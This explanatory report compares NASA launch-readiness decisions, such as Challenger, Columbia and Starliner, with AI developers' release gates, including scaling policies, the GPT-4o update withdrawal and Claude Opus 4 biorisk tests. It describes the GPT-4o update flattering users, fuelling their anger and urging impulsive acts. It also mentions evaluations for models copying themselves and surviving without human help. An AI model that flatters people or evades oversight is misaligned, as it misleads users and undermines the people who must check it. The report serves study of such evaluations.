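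Accounts differ on whether the team broke a rule. Busse, the NASA official leading the inquiry, took the preliminary view that it had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*. He said that the rules banned launching with lightning within five miles of the pad and that none had been recorded that close, though lightning had struck the ground 17.8 miles away sixteen minutes before launch. The Space Review puts that limit at three miles and argues that the team had adequate rules and ignored them.

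Busse was speaking before his full board had met, and the distance to the lightning does not show whether the launch met the rule on thick, freezing cloud, which was the rule meant to prevent a discharge like this one. If the meteorologist could not tell whether the cloud layer was within the limit, the team had no basis for treating the rule as satisfied.

The site also had instruments that might have settled the matter. According to the National Research Council's *Meteorological Support for Space Operations* (1988), NASA and the Air Force were operating the largest network of electric-field sensors in the world, but its readings were not yet part of the launch criteria. Similarly, on the morning of the Challenger launch, the ice team had measured the temperature of the boosters but had no limit to compare it with.

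The Space Review contrasts this with a launch attempt that went better, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in November 1985. The meteorologist, sitting in the control centre, warned the Air Force test director that the high-altitude winds were about to change and recommended sending up an optional last balloon. Others objected that they already had enough data to launch. The test director ordered the balloon anyway, and 15 minutes before the planned launch its data showed winds 18 percent beyond what the rocket could withstand. The meteorologist later received a medal.

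### Lightning rules since 1988

After the loss of Atlas-Centaur 67, the Air Force and NASA set up a scientific panel to advise them on lightning, and they substantially revised the rules in 1988. By the time of Roeder and McNamara's survey there were 12 rules. They included limits on electric-field sensor readings and reduced the permitted thickness of freezing cloud to 4,500 feet.

One of the lightning criteria, the "Good Sense" rule, applies when none of the others does. If the weather team sees any other hazardous condition, it must report it to the official in charge of the launch, who may hold the countdown at any time for unstable weather. Managers can therefore no longer argue that no criterion applies to a lightning hazard, as Mulloy had argued about the joint temperature, but the official can still decide to launch.

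The weather team, which can have eight members, has a stricter rule for its own judgements. It needs "clear and convincing evidence, and unanimous agreement" before it reports that a launch meets the lightning criteria. If one member has any doubt, the team treats the criterion as violated, so a meteorologist's "I'm go if you are" would now count as a no. This written rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch.

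Roeder and McNamara report that the lightning rules had delayed 35 percent of launch attempts at Cape Canaveral and cancelled nearly 5 percent. Each cancellation cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million. No rocket launched under the modern rules had triggered lightning by the time of their survey. That record is good evidence that the rules are safe, but it cannot show how many of the delays were necessary.

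Officials have therefore kept adjusting the limits as evidence has come in. In 1996 a rise in the electric field just after sunrise nearly stopped a shuttle launch. NASA paid for balloon measurements, which showed that the effect was too shallow to endanger a rocket, and officials relaxed the limit. In 2003 they immediately tightened another rule after research aircraft found dangerous electric fields outside what forecasters were counting as the edge of a cloud.

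Stricter rules can also lead to more waivers. The National Academies' *Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements*, a chapter of the 1988 report, noted that launch directors had issued an average of two waivers per shuttle launch. The panel feared that overcautious weather rules would force directors to issue more. It wanted NASA to measure the danger each condition posed and set the limits accordingly.

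### The foam review before Columbia

The next shuttle accident began with insulating foam that came off the External Tank. The design did not allow for this, but it may have happened on every flight. Falling foam often damaged the Orbiter's heat-shielding tiles, which technicians replaced as routine maintenance. On STS-112 in October 2002, a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where struts joined the tank to the Orbiter's nose, and damaged part of a booster.

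Managers had classed each earlier loss of foam from that ramp as an in-flight anomaly, but they gave this loss the lower status of "action", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). At the end of October, the readiness review for the next shuttle flight decided that the foam loss should not stop the launch. Managers first set the deadline for corrective action after that flight, then postponed it until after STS-107, the flight of Columbia. O-ring erosion had likewise become an action item in 1984, and no launch had to wait for a response to it.

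Foam hit Columbia's left wing 81.9 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. The Orbiter broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

One of the post-Challenger reforms had made it easier for NASA to accept foam loss. NASA had begun labeling problems "in-family" if they fell within past experience and "out-of-family" if they did not, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. It classified foam loss as in-family because it was familiar, even though it violated the design requirements. This made official the same reasoning NASA had used in its O-ring decisions before Challenger.

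Challenger's booster engineers had left a record of mounting concern before the launch, but the board found no such record for Columbia. The objections came after launch, when engineers who had seen film of the foam strike asked for Defense Department pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through proper channels. They asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how, although the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous. The board concluded that managers had asked engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, as in the Challenger teleconference.

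Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, was also due to manage launch preparations for a later shuttle flight, STS-114, and wanted to avoid delaying it. The board called her two roles a conflict of interest. The engineers dropped a slide about the need for better pictures, and a manager reduced their uncertain analysis to a short spoken summary for Ham's team.

The board also criticised the readiness review because a consensus that everybody signs "in effect renders no one accountable". NASA had required more signatures after Challenger, but each signature certified only one part of the system, and nobody who signed had to defend the decision to fly despite the falling foam. The board found that managers had undone many of the other changes made after 1986 as NASA cut its safety staff and gave more work to contractors.

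### Two "no-go" votes on STS-121

By 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, who had chaired the safety panel in 1987, took part in readiness reviews but did not report to the shuttle programme. In June that year, both recorded "no-go" for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident.

Scolese and O'Connor were worried about the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered brackets on the tank. NASA had removed a larger foam ramp after it shed a piece in 2005, but had not yet redesigned these. The programme itself had rated catastrophic damage from their foam as probable at some point in the shuttle's remaining life. Scolese and O'Connor wanted the ramps redesigned before the launch.

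The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. He gave several reasons:

- The crew could inspect the Orbiter in space and, if it was damaged, shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He therefore saw the foam as a risk to the vehicle more than to the crew.
- He thought that the "probable" rating overstated the danger on a single flight, since earlier shuttles had flown with the same ramps.
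- NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. A long delay would squeeze the flights needed to finish the station into less time, and he expected that to create dangerous schedule pressure later.

The first reason was the strongest, and the two objectors accepted it. They did not appeal, because they believed the crew could return safely even if the Orbiter could not. The third reason was weaker, since NASA could also have relieved the pressure by flying fewer missions or retiring the shuttle later. Griffin said he would move to end the programme if it lost another Orbiter.

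STS-121 launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely. The safe landing is weak evidence about who was right, because even if the ramps had carried a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the Orbiter, the flight would have had a 99 percent chance of surviving them.

### The STS-119 valve

A valve problem in early 2009 ended differently. Three valves on the Orbiter kept the External Tank at the right pressure by controlling how much hydrogen gas flowed back to it from the engines. After a flight in November 2008, technicians found that a piece of one valve had broken off. A loose fragment might puncture a pipe, and a damaged valve might let through too much gas.

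The next flight, STS-119, was due to launch in February. Engineers did not know how likely another valve was to crack or how much damage a fragment would do, and they could not find out either from measurements during the countdown. On 20 February, after a readiness review that lasted most of a day and into the night, managers declined to approve the launch. Engineers fired fragments at sample pipes and developed a better way to find small cracks, which they used to select valves for the flight. Managers approved the launch at another review on 6 March, and the shuttle lifted off on 15 March and returned safely.

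William Gerstenmaier, the associate administrator who chaired the agency's reviews, treated the missing evidence as a reason to wait, without requiring anyone to show that the valve would fail. The delay was also only about a month, and engineers could name the tests that would help, whereas fixing the ice/frost ramps before STS-121 would have taken much longer.

### Certification and dissent today

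NASA now buys its astronauts' flights from companies, so a company first certifies its own spacecraft and NASA then checks that certification. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) describes the process. Offices within the commercial crew programme sign statements that they have finished specified work and can produce the evidence. The programme then holds a readiness review with the company. An agency review follows, and the associate administrator for space operations gives the final approval.

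At the end of each review, the chair polls every board member. Members are expected to comment on problems outside their own field as well as within it. The chair must consider the results but does not have to follow them.

An office that cannot meet the conditions for its statement generally has to file an exception describing the unfinished work and the risk to the flight. Somebody must finish the work before launch, or the chair of the board must accept the risk. An exception normally covers one mission, and NASA considers requests for longer ones case by case. A manager therefore cannot simply carry an exception from flight to flight, although the chair could approve a new one each time.

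The plan gives a board member three ways to respond to a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Anyone in the programme may raise a dissent. Board members must make sure that the board discusses each dissent and that the dissenter learns the result. The chair must then take the decision to more senior management, where the chair and a representative of the dissenter's organisation present the facts they agree on and their separate recommendations. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, up to the NASA administrator.

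The chair of a readiness review may still accept the risk and proceed, in which case NASA records the dissent. The programme also keeps an audio recording and minutes detailed enough to show how the board reached its decision. Under these rules, if an engineer had formally pursued Thiokol's objection, it would have had to go above Mulloy.

Uncrewed NASA missions on commercial rockets follow a separate directive, NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), which the agency renewed in April 2025. It sets out four steps:

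| Step | Time before launch | Who leads it | What it authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicle readiness review | 30 to 60 days | Launch Services Program manager | Joining the spacecraft to the rocket |
| Flight readiness review | 3 to 12 days | NASA launch manager | Final launch preparations |
| Launch readiness review | At least 1 day | Director for Launch Services, or the programme manager | The countdown |
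| Final poll | About 5 minutes | NASA launch manager | The terminal count, the last part of the countdown |

Everybody in the final poll, including the independent engineering and safety authorities, must say "go" before the terminal count can start. After that, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint. If a reading goes outside a mandatory limit with two minutes left, the launch stops without debate about whether the limit was too cautious.

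Officials can still waive a constraint before the terminal count begins, and this bar does not protect against dangers that no written constraint covers, such as the joint temperature in 1986.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft launched on 5 June 2024 with two NASA astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, for a test flight planned to last about a week. Engineers already knew of a helium leak in its propulsion system, but managers had judged it small enough to fly with. Some thrusters had also failed during an uncrewed test in 2022. On the way to the space station, Starliner developed more helium leaks, and five of its thrusters shut down.

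NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. Boeing argued that its tests showed the return would be safe. NASA's engineers were not confident that they could predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down. The agency's organisations favoured an uncrewed return at a review, and NASA announced that decision on 24 August. Starliner landed without trouble in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

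This time the contractor, Boeing, wanted to proceed, and NASA refused because of uncertainty. That refusal was easier than the one Thiokol's engineers had asked for, because the astronauts were safe on the station and another company could bring them back. Boeing and NASA had disagreed about how likely a failure was, so the uneventful landing did not prove NASA wrong.

NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, made the decision to launch Starliner look worse. The agency classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. CNN reported that the investigation found "critical vulnerabilities" in Starliner's propulsion system and in NASA's oversight of commercial flights. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said Starliner should not have carried a crew when it did.

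Formal dissent, exceptions and a poll of every board member were all available before that launch. But under the 2021 plan, NASA decided how closely to examine each system based on how risky it judged the company's work to be. If NASA underestimated that risk, its staff would look less closely and have less evidence for an objection.

### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA tested its Orion spacecraft without a crew on Artemis I, a flight around the Moon in late 2022. *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System* (Kress, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) describes how NASA certified the rocket for that mission. One step was to confirm that the design could handle the mission. For any condition outside the design's limits, engineers had to justify flying or managers had to accept the risk. A waiver could also lead to a new assessment of the hazard, so that managers would know how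 much risk remained.

Orion's heat shield raised this kind of problem. It was supposed to wear away evenly, but pieces of charred material broke off in more than 100 places during the capsule's return. NASA's engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it as the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and came down again. The shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, was already in place.

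In December 2024 Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced that Artemis II would keep that shield and follow a different path through the atmosphere to limit the cracking. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, objected publicly that NASA did not understand the damage well enough to rely on its predictions. Isaacman reviewed the question with NASA's engineers and outside critics in January 2026 and upheld the decision, but Camarda was not persuaded. Artemis II flew around the Moon in April, and its four astronauts returned safely.

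NASA had a better case for flying Artemis II than the shuttle programme had for flying with its O-rings. It had identified a physical cause, tested it and changed the flight to reduce the stress on the shield. Still, Richard Feynman's objection about the cracked bridge applies. If a shield cracks when it was not designed to, the capsule's survival does not show that the shield has a safety margin. The condition of the Artemis II shield is therefore better evidence of whether NASA's prediction was right than the crew's safe return.

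### What a recorded dissent achieves

Recording a dissent makes it hard for a senior manager to decide without knowing about it. Unlike Moore and Aldrich before the Challenger launch, Griffin heard from both of his objectors before STS-121. Recording a dissent also brings out reasons that other people can test. Griffin's decision depended largely on the crew being able to shelter on the station, so a later mission that could not reach the station would have needed a different argument.

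A dissent procedure helps less when the evidence is missing. A dissenter can say that nobody knows whether a part is safe, but the chair can answer that the risk is acceptable. The managers in charge of STS-119 delayed the launch because they themselves wanted more tests. At the October 2002 review, a dissent procedure could have helped only if somebody there had thought the foam was dangerous enough to object.

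Some disagreement may also never become a formal dissent. Roger Boisjoly accepted that the decision belonged to managers, so under today's rules he might have chosen to disagree but support the decision. The chair would then not have had to take his objection any higher.

NASA does let one person stop a launch in some cases, such as when a member of the weather team has doubts or someone does not give a "go" in the final poll for an uncrewed mission. Those delays are often short, because the weather changes or technicians fix the fault. An objection to a heat shield or a fuel tank can ground a vehicle for a year or more, which is a reason to let a senior official weigh it against the consequences of waiting. But that official may also be responsible for the schedule, and the last appeal is to the administrator, whose agency has an interest in launching.

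## AI developers write their first release gates, 2019 to 2024

AI developers made their first go/no-go decisions without written criteria. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of coherent prose, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

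OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. The smallest, released in February, had 124 million parameters, also called weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a larger one. This caution made sense because OpenAI could not recall a model once people had downloaded its weights.

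In May OpenAI listed factors it was weighing, including how soon others would build a similar model, any evidence of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses, but it did not set a result that would stop the next release. In August it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider.

The evidence was mixed. OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Other evidence favored release. Solaiman and colleagues had found people discussing misuse online but no sign of them building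 tools for it, though the researchers acknowledged that state-backed groups would be harder to spot. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it achieved less each month.

OpenAI based its decision to release the full model partly on a survey by researchers at Cornell University. People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI considered the increase small. Shuttle reviewers had accepted O-ring erosion by making a similar comparison with the last flight. The comparison was more reasonable for GPT-2, because the public already had a model nearly as convincing. But without a fixed limit, a developer could justify a long series of small increases this way.

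The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI's announcement for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence, whether or not the company was right to withhold the model.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's next gate was a joint board with Microsoft, set up to review new systems before release. It became known as the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and used its models in its own products.

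Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the case in 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the test had used GPT-4.

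OpenAI's directors received no formal report of the test. One of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reported that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear what Altman knew at that meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one.

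People at OpenAI also disagreed about which models needed a review. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, testified that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model had to go to the board, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Gizmodo reported that Ilya Sutskever, another senior OpenAI figure, claimed in memos that Altman had cited OpenAI's general counsel when playing down the need for approval. When Murati asked the general counsel, he was "confused where sam got that impression".

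Much of this account comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, some of them testifying in a rival's lawsuit. The India test is better supported because Microsoft confirmed it. Microsoft already had the model and could run it without the board's approval, so the gate depended on Microsoft choosing to wait. The dispute over which models needed review showed that a manager could also avoid the board by deciding that a model did not need review.

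### Thresholds and test dates in the first written frameworks

Three developers then published rules for their own releases. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three have since replaced their original versions, Anthropic in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025.

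Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways:

- Access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
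- It passed at least half of a set of tasks that tested early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Each task would take a human expert about two to eight hours, and the model passed if it succeeded once in ten attempts.

An evaluator could check the self-copying threshold by counting passes, but the catastrophe threshold depended on expert judgement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, a model was "high" for weapons if it gave someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard had the letter X in place of percentages.

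Google DeepMind set seven "critical capability levels" covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model would reach the first of the two levels for AI research if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of improvements in algorithms (Google DeepMind, 2024).

The three companies scheduled tests mainly by growth in "effective compute", which measures the computing power used in training and counts better techniques as additional computing power. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of such improvements. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

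A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the warning point could then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5. This protection depended on Anthropic correctly identifying the danger level.

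### What had to be in place before release

The first written framework, Anthropic's, set separate conditions for training an ASL-3 model and for using one. Before training could continue, the company needed security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights, and it had to define ASL-4. Before the model could be deployed, even internally to Anthropic's own staff, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get help from it that could lead to catastrophe. The company also required automatic detection of misuse and records of what people asked the model.

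Anthropic promised to pause training if a test gave a warning before security measures were ready. It could still conclude that the test had been too conservative, but before resuming it would have to write new tests and update the policy with the approval of its board of directors. These requirements made it harder to reclassify a warning quietly, as the booster project had done with eroded seals.

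Google DeepMind set less definite conditions. It described several levels of security and of deployment safeguards, but had not yet matched them to its seven thresholds. If a model reached a warning level before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing a more precise test. The company expected to have the framework working by early 2025, well before it thought the risks would appear.

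### From a risk score to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI based release decisions on risk grades, which it gave each model first without safeguards and then with them. It could deploy a model only if every risk category was graded "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop a model further only if every category was "high" or below.

OpenAI illustrated the process with an imaginary model that had just finished training and was unusually persuasive:

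1. The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, grades the model "high" for persuasion without safeguards. This means that its writing is as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
2. The head of the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, accepts the evidence. OpenAI must now hold back the model and protect its weights from likely thieves, such as foreign disinformation groups.
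3. The team proposes safeguards and the advisory group agrees. The company's leadership approves the plan, and the board of directors does not overrule it.
4. The team repeats the tests with the safeguards in place. The grade is now "medium", an outside auditor confirms it, and OpenAI may release the model.

If the grade had stayed at "high", OpenAI could not have released the model but could have kept developing it. At "critical", it would have had to stop development too, except for work to make the model safer. Low grades in the other three categories would not have lifted either restriction.

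The second grade left room for judgement. OpenAI noted that limiting a model to trusted users could count as a safeguard, so the same model might be "high" for the public and "medium" for a few selected customers. That is sensible, because risk depends on who has access, but somebody still had to decide how much a restriction reduced the risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but found it very vague. He thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

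OpenAI used the new process in spring 2024 for its GPT-4o model. A company representative quoted by the Sun Journal recalled realising there would be little time for testing. In April he and senior executives agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. A fallback like this makes it easier to decide against launching a model, because the company can still keep its launch date. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities.

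### Who could say no

The table gives the roles as the three companies first published them.

| Role | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended a decision | Nobody named | Safety Advisory Group, using the Preparedness team's reports | Nobody named |
| Decided on release | Nobody named | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive chose | Nobody named |
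| Could reverse the decision | Nobody named | Board of directors | Nobody named |
| Oversaw compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer, reporting to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, overseen by the board | Nobody named |

Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, before changing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made sure the company followed the policy and reported on compliance every quarter. Anthropic did not specify who would approve a release until October 2024, when the updated *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gave that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together.

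OpenAI's decision chain was the clearest of the three, but its advisers had little power. The leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group and could decide without it. OpenAI wrote that the group could not "filibuster", meaning that it could not block a release by withholding its advice. Under the 1986 launch procedure, a contractor could in principle stop the process by refusing to sign. But OpenAI required the group's head to send each case to both the board and the leadership, so that the directors would not have to rely on the chief executive to tell them about a problem, as they had with the India test.

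### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

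The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could keep it while accepting very different risks. For the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) restated the limits from its 2023 framework, which allowed it to deploy models rated "medium" risk or lower and to continue developing models rated "high" or lower.

### Anthropic's first compliance review

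In October 2024, after a year under its policy, Anthropic published a review of how well it had complied. It reported four shortfalls and judged that each had posed minimal risk.

| Original requirement | What happened | How Anthropic resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | It finished the latest tests three days late, and the policy had not clearly defined the interval | It clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months |
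| Use the autonomy tasks listed in the policy | It substituted tasks it thought were better, although on one reading it first had to update the policy | It stopped prescribing particular tests |
| Draw out the model's full abilities | Some tests left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step | It began tracking such gaps |
| Keep a sixfold safety buffer | It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and could not measure it with confidence | It dropped the figure and asked for informal forecasts |

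Three days made little difference, and Anthropic used them to improve the tests. It also had a plausible reason for the longer interval. It had found that a three-month deadline pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

The buffer mattered more because it was meant to protect against whatever happened between tests. Anthropic was right to admit that it could not measure the buffer, since a figure nobody can check gives false comfort. But it then had twice as long between regular tests and no fixed margin to cover the gap. It argued that abilities were still improving smoothly enough that rough predictions would do. Richard Feynman had criticised NASA for relaxing its rules on engine parts when the parts failed to meet them. Anthropic's changes were somewhat similar, though it published them with its reasons and needed its board's approval.

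Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a stricter burden of proof. Under the 2023 version, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless a test produced a warning. Under the new version, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also added a rule that, where the policy was unintentionally unclear, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. The two people who decided on releases would therefore also settle doubts about what the rules required, whereas at Cape Canaveral one weather officer's doubt is enough to treat a lightning rule as violated.

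## Releases decided on inconclusive evidence, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The test results before release were good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, a concern that nobody had measured. Over the next three months, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model without knowing whether it had crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

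### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives the fullest account of the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked useful alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

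OpenAI had checked the model in four ways before the launch:

- Automated tests measured its mathematics, programming and conversation.
- Experienced staff talked to it at length, in sessions that OpenAI informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mainly for help that it might give to malicious users.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried it, and OpenAI compared their reactions with reactions to the old version.

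Only OpenAI's safety tests worked like NASA's hard criteria, in that a bad result could block a launch. The company also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results mostly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The automated results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these subjective impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

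OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a later, longer account, it called the launch "the wrong call".

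The testers had examined the model closely and thought something was wrong, but they had no measurement to set against the results that favoured release. Roger Boisjoly was in much the same position when he was asked to quantify his concern about cold seals. The user trial was also a poor check for this fault, because people often like flattery.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block one. It said it would block a launch based on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

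These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not explain how strong a doubt has to be to delay an update, or who decides. It also did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless updates the new rule might delay. In this case, a delay would have done little harm because ChatGPT already had a working model.

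### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic had difficulty with a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

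Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for the new models, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic can be confident that it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing a rule-in test, which is harder, shows that a model has the ability, but these tests usually require a trial with human participants. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, so a strong model could easily score too high for Anthropic to rule out the ability, even though the score didn't prove that the model was dangerous.

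The most direct evidence came from a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much.

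Anthropic's threat analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and found that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible, because Anthropic gave each of the two averages a margin of 13 points either way. If the group without Claude had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, which is above the limit.

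The other biological tests had mixed results. The table also includes Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed alongside Opus 4.

| Test | Level for comparison | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plan, score relative to no Claude | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
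| Second long virology task | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1 percent | Above | Above |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in level on one virology task but was far below the limit on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic considered the grading of the weapons test unreliable. The questions with images were no longer informative because the previous model had already beaten the experts on them. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially more risk in some steps towards a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, every participant made at least one critical mistake.

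One team at Anthropic ran the tests and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The report included scores for every version tested during training, in case the final version did worse than an earlier one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards. They had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

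Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2. The model's scores on the virology tasks were in the middle range, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation, and the version tested in the planning trial was probably weaker than the one released. Anthropic planned further analysis but did not expect it to change the decision. The ratio of 1.70 supports that view, as does the finding by Deloitte's specialists that Sonnet 4 was similar to the previous model. Even so, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 more benefit of the doubt than it gave Opus 4.

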